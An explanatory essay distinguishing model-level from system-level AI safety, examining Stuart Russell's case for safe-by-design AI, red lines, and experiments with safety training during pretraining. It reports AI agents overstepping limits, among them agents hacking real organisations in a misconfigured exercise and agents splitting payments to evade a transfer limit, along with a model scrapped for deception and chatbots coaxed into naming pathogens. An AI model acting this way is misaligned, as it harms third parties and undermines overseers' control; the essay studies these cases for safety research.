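# Making AI Safe or Building Safe AI: Safety as a Property of Models and of Systems

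## Models, systems and two separate questions about safety

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of its work ends in a claim that some AI is safe, or safe enough for a particular use. These claims differ in two ways that people often confuse. First, developers may have built a capable AI and added safety afterwards, or designed it to be safe from the start. Second, the claim may be about a trained model, which is roughly the set of numbers that training produces, or about the whole product through which people use that model.

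This difference matters when a company tests a chat model, finds that it reliably declines dangerous requests, and then connects it to software that places orders or runs programs. The test results still hold for the chat model alone, but they may not hold for the new product. Researchers have begun to measure whether they do.

### One model in three places

Suppose three firms license the same large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. None of them changes any of the numbers inside the model. The first firm sells it as a tutor for eight-year-olds. The second connects it to a pharmacy's stock records and ordering software. The third has it write software, with access to a command line, a code repository and the internet.

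The tutor has a different audience. An explanation of how much of a medicine is dangerous may help a nurse but be unsafe to give a child. A similar problem has already occurred with Kumma, a talking teddy bear that FoloToy sold and that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI cut off the company's access after a consumer group found that the bear gave children dangerous instructions and raised adult topics, as International Business Times UK reported in *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. Child-focused filters only partly solve this problem. All the AI toys that Common Sense Media (2026) tested had guardrails (checks around the model that block unsafe inputs or outputs), but 27% of the toys' outputs were still unsuitable for children.

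*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes how a scaffold, the program wrapped around a model, parses the model's output and executes the commands in it. The pharmacy ordering tool works this way. Somebody may notice a misplaced decimal point in a chat answer before acting on it, but the ordering tool would already have placed an order with the same mistake.

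The important change for the coding agent is in what it can reach. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe hacking exercises in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude models were meant to attack practice machines. The agents' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online, and the agents broke into three real organisations using weak passwords and other basic techniques. The model also mattered. In one incident, an older model concluded that its target was probably real and carried on, while in another, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped.

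Even identical outputs from a model could have different consequences in the three places, but in practice the outputs differ too. A model computes a fixed function of its input, apart from some randomness in the choice of words, and the surrounding software supplies much of that input, including standing instructions, descriptions of tools and the results of earlier steps.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to isolate one such change. They built a toy bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting a payment to get around the limit. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same prompts and rules with and without a working transfer tool. Llama never broke the rules in what it wrote when it had no tool. With the tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of plain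 requests and 85% of requests that disguised the payment as an internal adjustment, but in only 12% of requests that cited an emergency. The comparison is slightly uneven, because a model without the tool can only write about transfers. Still, someone who read only the chat transcripts would have badly misjudged the agent.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found the same kind of gap in five open models. Some of their tasks were in healthcare, with tools for retrieving a patient's record or drafting a medication plan. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. These figures do not measure the effect of tool access alone, because the tool versions of the prompts also named the tools to use. The 10% figure, for Command R, also makes the model look safer than it is, because it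 called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and made an unsafe call every time it did.

These are all fairly small or fairly old open models, and their results don't establish that wrapping a model in software generally makes it less safe. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task into pieces for separate workers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Splitting often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so some of that drop may reflect a change in the questions more than a change in the models' dispositions. The averages also hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered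 Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras scored answers, while the other two teams scored actions, so the results do not really conflict. All three sets of results are consistent with his conclusion that each configuration needs its own test.

### Where the model ends

Saying that the model stayed the same while the system changed requires a clear distinction between the two, and official documents define it poorly. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and read over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which only describe a model as some part of a system. Most official definitions derive from OECD reports, and the OECD's own usage has changed. In 2019 it used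 "model" to mean a representation of the system's surroundings. By 2024 a single OECD document used the word for a representation, a component, any mapping from inputs to outputs, and the policy that picks an agent's actions. Companies are also inconsistent. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and "System Cards" from GPT-4 onwards, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filtering in the product around the model.

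Sun and colleagues answer with two pairs of definitions. The conceptual pair gives the idea: a model is the reasoning or knowledge core that infers outputs from inputs, and a system is the machine that takes inputs from an environment and affects that environment. A model by itself therefore never acts on anything. The operational pair is for sorting real cases, and covers only today's neural networks:

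- A **model** consists of trained parameters together with their architecture, in the narrow sense of the exact computation that applies those parameters to an input.
- A **system** consists of one or more models, an interface through which inputs arrive and outputs leave, and the configuration that ties these to any other components.

As a working test, an item belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. A fine-tuned adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains later and attaches to a model whose original parameters stay frozen. It belongs to the model because it is a component, training produced its numbers, and it has no use on its own. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation, such as "You are a patient tutor for young children". Even if the operator stores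 it as a permanent part of the product, it belongs to the system rather than the model because it is written text with no trained parameters.

The test classifies things by what they consist of, regardless of how much they change behaviour. An adapter and a prompt might make the tutor equally reluctant to discuss weapons, but the test would still classify them differently. Prompts can have large effects. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena, 2026) varied only the wording of the system prompt for six models, and the rate of safe tool calls changed by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A Shanghai court convicted the makers of AlienChat, a companion app that produced obscene material. The defendants had blamed the language model they had licensed, but the court looked at the app's prompts, safety settings and design.

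Some components are hard to classify. A filter that screens a model's outputs may be a handwritten list of banned words or a trained classifier with its own parameters. Sun and colleagues treat trained parts as one model when they jointly produce a single inference and cannot do so separately. By that rule, a trained filter seems to be a second model inside the same system. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools an agent can call are part of the system. These distinctions matter because laws such as the EU's AI Act give model providers and system providers different duties.

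### Systems inside systems

Engineers have long agreed that a "system" has no fixed size. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to hazard analysis, defines a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal, and adds that a system may contain subsystems and be part of a larger system. The analyst chooses the boundary, and the handbook advises including whatever the designers have some control over. In a NASA planning template, "system" can mean a whole spacecraft, its avionics, or one card within the avionics.

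To the firm that sells it, the coding agent is a system made up of a model, a scaffold, tools and permissions. A customer installs it in an automated pipeline that also tests code, stores passwords and releases updates to the public. For the customer, the pipeline is the system and the agent is a component. Lu and Bengio make the same point about assurance, which means building justified confidence that something is safe. They say that when an assured system becomes part of a larger one, it needs assurance again at that level. They allow a bare model to count as the "system under assurance", which Sun and colleagues' definitions rule out, but this is only a disagreement about the word "system". The vendor's statement that its agent is safe covers only what the vendor included in the system, which may not include the customer's passwords.

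### Words for what can go wrong

Harm is the injury, death, lost money or leaked secret that people want to avoid, such as a patient poisoned by an overdose. A hazard is an earlier state of the system that will lead to harm if conditions around the system are bad enough, such as an order for ten times the intended dose waiting in the pharmacy's dispatch queue. If a pharmacist catches the order, there was a hazard but no harm. The *STPA Handbook* separates the two because designers can control hazards but not harm, which also depends on conditions outside the system. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that would carry radioactive material towards a city, but they can work to prevent the release.

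The severity of a hazard depends on the deployment context, meaning the people, organisation, physical setting and other systems around the AI. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised agreed on this, according to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025). One of the report's examples is a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of somebody who needs assistance.

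A specification states exactly which behaviour is acceptable. Yu and colleagues' toy bank, for example, specified that no single transfer may exceed $1,000. Verification shows that a product meets its specification, for instance by proving or testing that the bank's software rejects every larger transfer. Validation checks whether the specification and the product serve the real need in real use. In NASA's terms, verification concerns whether "the product was done right" and validation whether "the right product was done". In one run, the agent was asked to move $2,000 and sent $1,000 twice. Each transfer met the limit, but together they defeated its purpose. The researchers had anticipated this and had written the rule against splitting, but a bank with only the $1,000 limit could have verified its software perfectly and still failed validation.

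### When safety enters, and what bears it

These terms let us restate the two distinctions as two questions. The first is when safety enters the development process. Retrofitted safety consists of measures that developers add once an AI's capabilities exist, while safety by design follows from how they built the AI, in ways they can explain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes this as the difference between making AI safe and making safe AI. Older branches of engineering have a version of the same argument. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that teams designing chemical plants and similar installations too often analyse safety after most of the design work. By then the software is too complex to assure, any change is likely to introduce new problems, and the pressure not to find serious faults can turn the analysis into a formality.

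The second question is what bears the safety. A model-level claim holds that a model is safe across a stated range of systems and contexts. A system-level claim holds that one configured system is safe in one stated context. It is easy to assume that the answers come in pairs, so that late safety means a filter around the model and early safety means something inside it. Leveson's argument already breaks the pairing, because the early safety she wants belongs to the whole plant. All four combinations are possible:

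| | The model bears the safety | The system bears the safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Added later** | Further training teaches a finished language model to refuse harmful requests | A bank connects an existing model to its payment software, then adds a block on large transfers |
| **Designed in** | The Scientist AI Predictor, whose training never rewards a forecast for its effects on the world | A pharmacy tool whose builders planned from the start that the model could only draft orders and a pharmacist would send them |

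Lu and Bengio describe the Predictor, the least familiar of the four, as a model that estimates how probable events are and what a proposed action would probably lead to. They argue that it has no incentive to manipulate people towards one outcome because its training objective ignores the effects of its forecasts. This argument is based on how the model is built, as safety by design requires, though it could still be wrong. The pharmacy tool is just as much a product of design, but its builders may have used an ordinary language model whose behaviour nobody can guarantee.

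The answer to the first question can differ between levels, even for the same component. Suppose a firm installs the Predictor in front of a coding agent it already sells, to judge each action before the agent carries it out. Any safety the Predictor has was built in by design, but the agent's safety was retrofitted by adding the Predictor.

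## Making AI safe or making safe AI: Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, thinks most people who work on AI safety start too late. He made this case to the US Senate twice in 2023, then in the article *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, and most bluntly in his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* In the talk, he said that people who speak of "making AI safe" assume that somebody hands them an AI and that their job begins then. He compared them to people who watch an alien spaceship land and then have to make whatever is inside it safe for humanity. He called this hopeless and wanted researchers to build AI that is safe because of how it is built.

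His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody understands how today's leading models work.
2. Nobody can make a high-confidence statement about the safety of something they do not understand.
3. Training that developers add afterwards makes bad behaviour rarer but does not rule it out.
4. So anyone who wants high confidence has to get it from the way the AI is constructed.

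### Understanding and confidence

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, contrasts two ways of building AI. For most of the field's history, researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically and combined them, and they could usually predict whether a change would help. Deep learning replaced this with end-to-end training, in which a computer makes quintillions of small adjustments to billions of numbers until the whole system performs well. Russell argues that nobody can say what principles these numbers implement, even though anyone with access can read them.

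In one of Russell's examples, his research group showed that an average Go player, using an odd but legal style of play, could beat programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. The programs' ratings did not reflect this weakness. He also thinks that nobody knows what goals language models have. They learn to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell or court, so the models may pick up similar goals. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent pages urging a married journalist to leave his wife.

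An engineer who certifies a bridge doesn't need to track every crystal in the steel, because she knows the few quantities that determine whether it will stand. Researchers have tried to understand language models, and Russell mentions hundreds of papers on their inner workings. But in his view they still lack the engineer's kind of knowledge, which would let them predict a failure before it happened.

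The premise about confidence is too strong as stated. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, and they had good grounds for thinking it fairly safe. Russell holds up medicine as one of the models for AI, and drug regulators rely on trials at least as much as on knowledge of how a drug works.

Something similar is possible for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of after-the-fact training that ends with a statistical test. The developer chooses a limit on harmfulness and a level of confidence, and the procedure rejects any model that fails to meet the limit with that confidence. This provides a statistical guarantee without anyone needing to understand the model, but the guarantee covers only average harmfulness on prompts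 like those in the test, as scored by another trained model.

A trial provides evidence about conditions that resemble it. In a drug trial, nobody is searching for the one combination of doses that the researchers forgot to try, but some chatbot users do search for the one prompt that gets past its training. The Go ratings were accurate for ordinary opponents but useless for predicting results against a player looking for a weakness. So a narrower form of the premise still holds. Developers who don't understand a system can be confident about its average behaviour but not about exceptions. This is probably enough for Russell's argument, because he worries most about behaviour that should never happen.

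### Rarer is not never

The after-the-fact training Russell has in mind is mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Russell grants that this makes racist remarks, improper medical advice and help with biological weapons less frequent, "although not to zero". He compares these methods to nuclear power stations that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". In an exercise with students at MIT, chatbots that had gone through such training took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and describe how people could obtain them.

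The chatbots in that exercise date from 2023, and experiments on training have since given a more detailed picture, but his logical point doesn't depend on those chatbots. If a model gives a forbidden answer once in a million conversations, and people hold a billion conversations with it each day, it gives a thousand forbidden answers a day.

Whether a thousand failures a day is too many depends on how harmful they are. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Most companies could live with a thousand rude replies a day, but even one usable recipe for a pathogen would be intolerable. Russell's argument therefore has little force against using after-the-fact training to correct ordinary faults. It applies to the small class of failures for which no realistic rate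 is low enough.

### Breeding bigger birds

Russell defends the conclusion with a satire. In his version of history, the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane soon lost out to a more promising technology, breeding larger and larger birds. Once the birds reached a wingspan of 150 to 200 feet, they could carry passengers, and most of the investment went to them. The breeders then asked the US aviation regulator for a certificate. Its officials pointed out that the birds had eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean in all the tests, and told the breeders to come back with proof of safety. The breeders lobbied Congress to get rid of the regulations.

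Russell hears AI companies complain that they could never comply with a rule requiring high confidence in safety, so such a rule would hand the lead to China. He replies that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can have high confidence, and that this is their problem rather than humanity's.

The joke assumes that a better technology already exists. Regulators in the story can ground the birds because somebody has at least flown an aeroplane a few hundred yards. Russell's nearest equivalent is the assistance game, a mathematical problem in which a machine has to serve people's interests without being certain what those interests are. A machine that solves this problem well has reason to ask before acting, to leave alone whatever it is unsure about, and to let people switch it off, since they may know something that it doesn't. By 2024 his colleagues had a version that could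 work out what a player was building in Minecraft and help. Russell acknowledged that such machines could not yet replace ChatGPT, and that researchers had not settled how they should treat many people at once, or people whose preferences change.

The premises do not show that construction can give high confidence. If training added afterwards cannot give it, we must get it some other way or do without it, and doing without it might mean not deploying the AI at all. Russell accepts this. He told the Senate that providers must show that their systems meet the safety criteria, and "If that's not possible, so be it."

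Russell's comparison to an alien spaceship is also a little unfair to developers. Unlike people who find such a ship, developers choose the training data and objective, can inspect every parameter of the trained model, and can start again if they dislike the result. But the comparison is accurate in the respect that matters to his argument, because nobody has a design that explains how the model works.

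### Red lines

A regulator who asked for proof that an AI is "safe" would have to define the word. Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that this is fairly easy for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to. It is harder for a general-purpose AI, which has countless uses and can do harm in as many ways. He therefore asks developers to prove only that their systems will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, which he calls red lines.

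*Make AI safe or make safe AI?* gives four examples of red lines, according to Creative Collaboration's *'AI red lines' campaign launches at U.N. Here's what they might be* (2025). AI systems should not try to copy themselves, break into other computers, give instructions for making bioweapons, or make false and harmful statements about real people. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), his second submission to the Senate, Russell says regulators should terminate any system that crosses a line and take it off the market. He adds that staying behind the lines is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also expects that developers who have to prove anything at all about their systems will have to learn how to make them predictable, a side effect that may matter more than the lines themselves.

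Russell later helped write the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which sets three tests for a good red line: the behaviour should be well defined, obviously unacceptable, and unacceptable everywhere. He and his co-authors admit that some of their own proposed red lines fail these tests. For instance, whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person intends and already knows.

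Even the clearer red lines depend on facts outside the model. The rule "no breaking into computer systems" covers only unauthorised break-ins, since companies pay people to attack their networks and report the weak points. The Claude agents that broke into three real organisations during a hacking exercise had permission to attack the practice machines, but the same commands crossed the line when sent to a different address. No proof about the model alone could show whether an action crosses the line, because that depends on who owns the target machine. Red lines of this kind apply to whole systems in their deployment contexts, although Russell usually presents them as demands on developers.

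The idea has gained wide support, at least in outline. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and a co-founder of OpenAI, signed a call by the campaign AI Red Lines for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. They did not specify which ones. Three months later, The Future Society brought together 76 experts to work out which risks should count as unacceptable, as it reports in *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

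Smith (2026), in *The Guarantee Is a Chimera*, objects to the demand for a guarantee. He argues that we cannot guarantee that a neural network will never cross a red line, for the same reasons that we cannot guarantee this of a person. Russell could accept this, since it is close to his own premise, and conclude that developers should use something other than a neural network for the parts that need a guarantee. The comparison with people also suggests another solution. A bank cannot guarantee that its manager is honest, but it can install a vault that opens only with two people's keys, which gives it grounds to trust the arrangement even if it has none to trust the manager.

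It is not entirely clear how much proof Russell wants. In the 2024 talk he asked for proof in advance. The World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the "gold standard" but allows other approaches, including a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Allowing these other approaches makes the demand easier to meet, but it also permits some of the testing that Russell had hoped to do without.

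### A system that needs no tests

Russell said in the same talk that if researchers do their job right, "we don't have to do any testing", because the AI will be safe by construction. Taken literally, this is hard to accept, because the industries he admires test constantly. Aircraft makers understand aerodynamics very well, but they still bend wings until they break and fly prototypes for months before passengers board.

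Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb test the United States carried out in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They were among the best physicists in the world, and they thought they understood the materials they were using. But they had assumed that lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, would hardly react, and it reacted a great deal. Their calculations could not have revealed the mistake because they relied on that assumption.

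Russell's claim depends mostly on the condition "if we do our job right", and testing is one of the main ways to find out whether people did. He may mean only that tests should not be the main evidence of safety, which is much more plausible. A programmer who has proved that a sorting routine works for every list doesn't need to try a million lists, though she should still check that her customer wanted the lists sorted. In the same talk, Russell himself proposes an off switch and an unremovable detector for violations as backups.

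### What "by design" can mean

In his July 2023 testimony, Russell describes reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI (Anthropic's technique of training a model on written principles) as methods for improving safety "after the fact". A few pages later, he lists the same two methods under research on systems that are "safe by design". He has a reason to, since both methods have a machine learn what people want, and he regards human-feedback training as a special case of an assistance game. But a method can hardly be both an after-the-fact fix and an alternative to such fixes unless "by design" means two different things.

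"Making safe AI" has at least three meanings. Safety can be *early*, meaning that developers put it in before the AI gained its capabilities. It can be *built in*, meaning that nobody can remove it without rebuilding or spoiling the AI. Or it can be *understood*, meaning that the builders can explain why an AI built this way will behave safely. Some common safety measures have one of these properties without the others, though people tend to assume that the three go together.

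A developer can remove papers about dangerous pathogens from the training text. No safety measure can come earlier than this. It is also fairly well built in, because no setting will restore a fact that the model never learned, although a user might supply the fact in a prompt, through a search tool or by further training. The builders only partly understand its effect. They can explain why a model does not recite a paper that was missing from its training text, but not whether it could work out the paper's contents from the ordinary biology that remained.

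Training on a written constitution is harder to classify as making AI safe or making safe AI. As *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models* explains, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied their principles by fine-tuning a language model after its main training. Another developer could put the same principles into the main training text and say that safety was introduced early. In both cases the effect lies in the model's parameters, where later training can weaken it. A constitution explains what the developers wanted, but not how billions of parameters produce the behaviour or when they will fail to, so people who have read it can easily overestimate how well they understand the model.

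The third case is a guardrail that the builders planned from the start. Suppose the first design of the pharmacy's ordering tool includes a check that blocks any order above a fixed dose. The check is early, and it is also built in if the dispatch software accepts orders only from the check, but not if an employee can bypass it. The builders understand it completely because it compares two numbers. If they had instead planned a trained classifier to spot suspicious orders, it would be just as early, but they would understand it no better than the model it guards.

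Russell's premises are about understanding, so his argument supports safety that builders understand, whether they add it early or late, although his slogan makes the matter sound like one of timing. If a bank adds a ten-line limit on transfers to a finished product, its engineers can explain the limit in full. A company that curates its training data from the first day may still end up with a model that nobody can explain. Early planning has practical advantages, such as those Leveson describes for chemical plants, where late changes tend to bring new faults, but it does not by itself produce the high confidence Russell wants.

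Whether safety is built in matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can download and alter. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that removing their guardrails was trivially easy. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported that he repeated the warning in November 2026 and suggested that manufacturers build into chips a security lock that users could not remove. Such a lock would be in the hardware that runs the model, so Russell does not rely only on how the model itself is built.

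### What you don't have can't leak

Chemical engineers had a similar argument half a century ago. In June 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a plant in Flixborough, England, releasing a cloud of hot cyclohexane that exploded and killed 28 people. One response was to add more alarms, valves and procedures. But in *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978), Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued that engineers should first ask why a plant needs so much of a dangerous substance. Often they could keep less of it, use a less hazardous one, run the plant at lower temperatures and pressures, or simplify it so that operators had fewer chances to make a mistake.

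The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, supported his argument. The gas that killed thousands of people came from a tank of methyl isocyanate, an intermediate product that was convenient to store but that the plant did not need to store in such quantity. The plant had protective equipment, but on the night of the leak much of it was switched off, under repair or too small for the job. Storing less of the chemical would have reduced the danger even when that equipment failed.

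Engineers now speak of inherently *safer* design, because removing one hazard leaves others in place. Kletz and Russell both argue for safety by design, but Kletz wanted the hazard to be absent, while Russell wants builders to be able to vouch for how their system behaves. A plant without cyclohexane cannot leak it, even if people understand little about the rest of the plant. Likewise, an agent without a payment tool cannot make a payment, whatever happens inside the model. Filtering dangerous papers out of the training data also follows Kletz's approach. A constitution is closer to an alarm or a valve, because the dangerous knowledge stays in the model and the model is trained to withhold it.

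This gives developers who cannot explain their models some confidence in the models' safety. But it also makes the models less useful, a drawback that chemical plants mostly avoid. A plant makes a few products, and its owners may be able to change how it makes them without losing any. People value a general-purpose AI for its breadth, and the biology that helps a doctor treat an infection overlaps with what would help somebody cause one.

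In *Principles of Engineering Safety* (2008), Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson sort engineers' safety principles into four groups: inherently safe design; safety reserves, such as building a bridge much stronger than its expected load requires; safe fail, such as a train that brakes when its driver lets go of a handle; and procedural safeguards, such as training and inspections. They argue that these principles protect against uncertainty as well as known risks. A bridge designer adds extra strength partly because her calculations may be wrong in ways she cannot foresee. The designers of the Castle Bravo test could have drawn a larger exclusion zone for the same reason.

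Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied the four groups to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). His version of safe fail is a model that gives no answer when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person. For inherently safe design, he proposes using interpretable models and excluding inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome. His use of the term is somewhat further from Kletz's and closer to Russell's. Excluding a misleading input removes a hazard, but making a model interpretable only makes hazards easier to find.

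### Aircraft came first and safety later

The history of aviation seems to count against Russell's argument. Nobody proved that the Wright brothers' machine was safe. Aircraft became safe because some of them crashed, investigators found out why, and designers changed the next ones. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until metal fatigue tore it open, and makers of later jets used the findings. Perhaps AI will become safe in the same way. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) says there is some truth in that hope, because AI agents will be of little use unless they are safe.

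The reply is that people can learn only from accidents that they survive. The Comet crashes were terrible but limited. Airlines could ground the remaining aircraft, and investigators had months to work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in a press release for AI Red Lines that with AI, "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". Withdrawing an AI model is also harder than grounding an aircraft, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Even if people survive an accident, they may learn from it too late, because AI changes faster than the institutions that would have to respond, as Windows on Theory points out.

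As a claim about AI in general, the reply goes too far. The accidents so far, including the talking bear and the three hacked organisations, have been survivable, and people have learned from them. Developers also learn from failures in tests, before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive. Russell's comment, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, was "I think it's about time". Earlier in 2026 he had called the behaviour of AI systems in tests "flashing warning signals" (The Star, *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*, 2026). A warning is useful only if somebody can learn from it, so he too relies on this kind of learning.

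The reply is much stronger as a claim about the worst failures. By Price's rule, an unsurvivable accident has to be extremely unlikely, not just unlikely, and nobody who lacks an understanding of the technology is in a good position to say that it is. Small accidents may also be poor preparation for large ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, go further and argue that safety measures can themselves be dangerous. If an AI is bound to fail eventually, measures that postpone the failure give it time to become more powerful, so the failure will do more damage. The argument depends on the assumption that the AI is bound to fail, which few safety researchers would grant. But it does show a weakness of safety by patching, since each patch may remove the small failure that would have warned people in time.

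Neither side has quite described how engineers worked when they had to prevent even the first accident. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, under a stadium in Chicago. They had calculated in advance how it should behave and had control rods ready to stop it. They also tested it in small steps, with an assistant pulling the last rod out a little at a time and Fermi comparing the neutron count with his prediction before allowing the next step. Developers of large language models can also increase model size in small steps, and they can predict quite well how a larger model's average error at guessing the next word will fall. But they have no comparable way to calculate which dangerous abilities or habits the larger model will have.

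## What experiments show about safety added late and safety trained in early

Russell's argument leads to a testable prediction. If safety added to a finished model is only a thin layer, it should wear off with further training or fail in situations the safety training did not cover. Safety that a model acquires while it is learning everything else should last longer and apply in more situations.

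Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, which uses most of the computing power, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that works the same way but uses higher-quality text. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. Customers may later fine-tune the assistant (train it further on their own data). Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so safety that first appears in post-training is retrofitted.

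### A thin layer of refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained to refuse harmful requests became more willing to comply after further training, even when the new data were harmless. In 2024 they suggested that this happens partly because safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. Most refusals begin with one of a few phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", and an answer that begins this way is unlikely to be harmful. Training can therefore prevent most harmful answers by making those openings more likely, while hardly changing anything else the model might write.

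*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites both findings among the reasons for moving safety into pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, describes late safety training as a "wrapper" that often suppresses what a model can do without removing it.

These results fit Russell's claim that adding safety training afterwards makes bad behaviour rarer but does not rule it out, but they don't show that training for safety earlier would work better. Testing that requires training comparable models both ways, which is so expensive that nearly all the experiments use small models.

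### Knowledge that a model never acquired

The best evidence for training safety in early comes from work on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to biological threats for the others. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

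The method added late was circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. The team compared the two approaches using a public set of biology questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. The researchers had to clean the set first, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%.

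Before any tampering, the two approaches worked about equally well, and neither did much damage to the models' other abilities. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of biological threats than before. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining, more than ten times what the post-training methods could withstand.

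O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect an attacker to find it harder to get good training text. Even the harmless research dataset and its questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering failed as a safeguard when the models could get the missing knowledge from another source. The team wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, as a search tool might, and the filtered models then did well. Circuit breaking held up better in this test because it also interfered with the models' use of what they had just read, but no defence withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

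How much this weakness matters depends on who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already find dangerous material gains less from a model that reads it to them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even use the weakness to its advantage by supplying the missing papers only to researchers it trusts.

It is uncertain whether filtering keeps working in much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering became more effective as models grew. But it calls for tests above 7 billion parameters, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a study that found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers often don't publish how much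 text they removed, so outsiders can hardly tell whether the method failed or the developer removed too little.

Developers can also go beyond filtering and train a model *against* a topic during pretraining. In *DETER* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, this training made the medical knowledge harder for the models to learn later. The largest model had only about a billion parameters, and *DETER* does not claim that the result extends to larger models or to knowledge that is actually dangerous.

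### Filtering works less well on behaviour

A developer may also want a model to know about something harmful but decline to help with it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained one model only on text that scored 0. For other models, they rewrote harmful text to explain the harm. For instance, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. They turned the worst text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, then rewrote those conversations as moral lessons.

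After similar post-training that included safety examples, all the models refused almost every harmful request. The differences appeared only when the team fine-tuned them on school maths problems, which had nothing to do with safety.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the most harmless text | 43.8% |
| Harmless text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
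| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of this, with warning tags and a search that avoids them | 8.4% |

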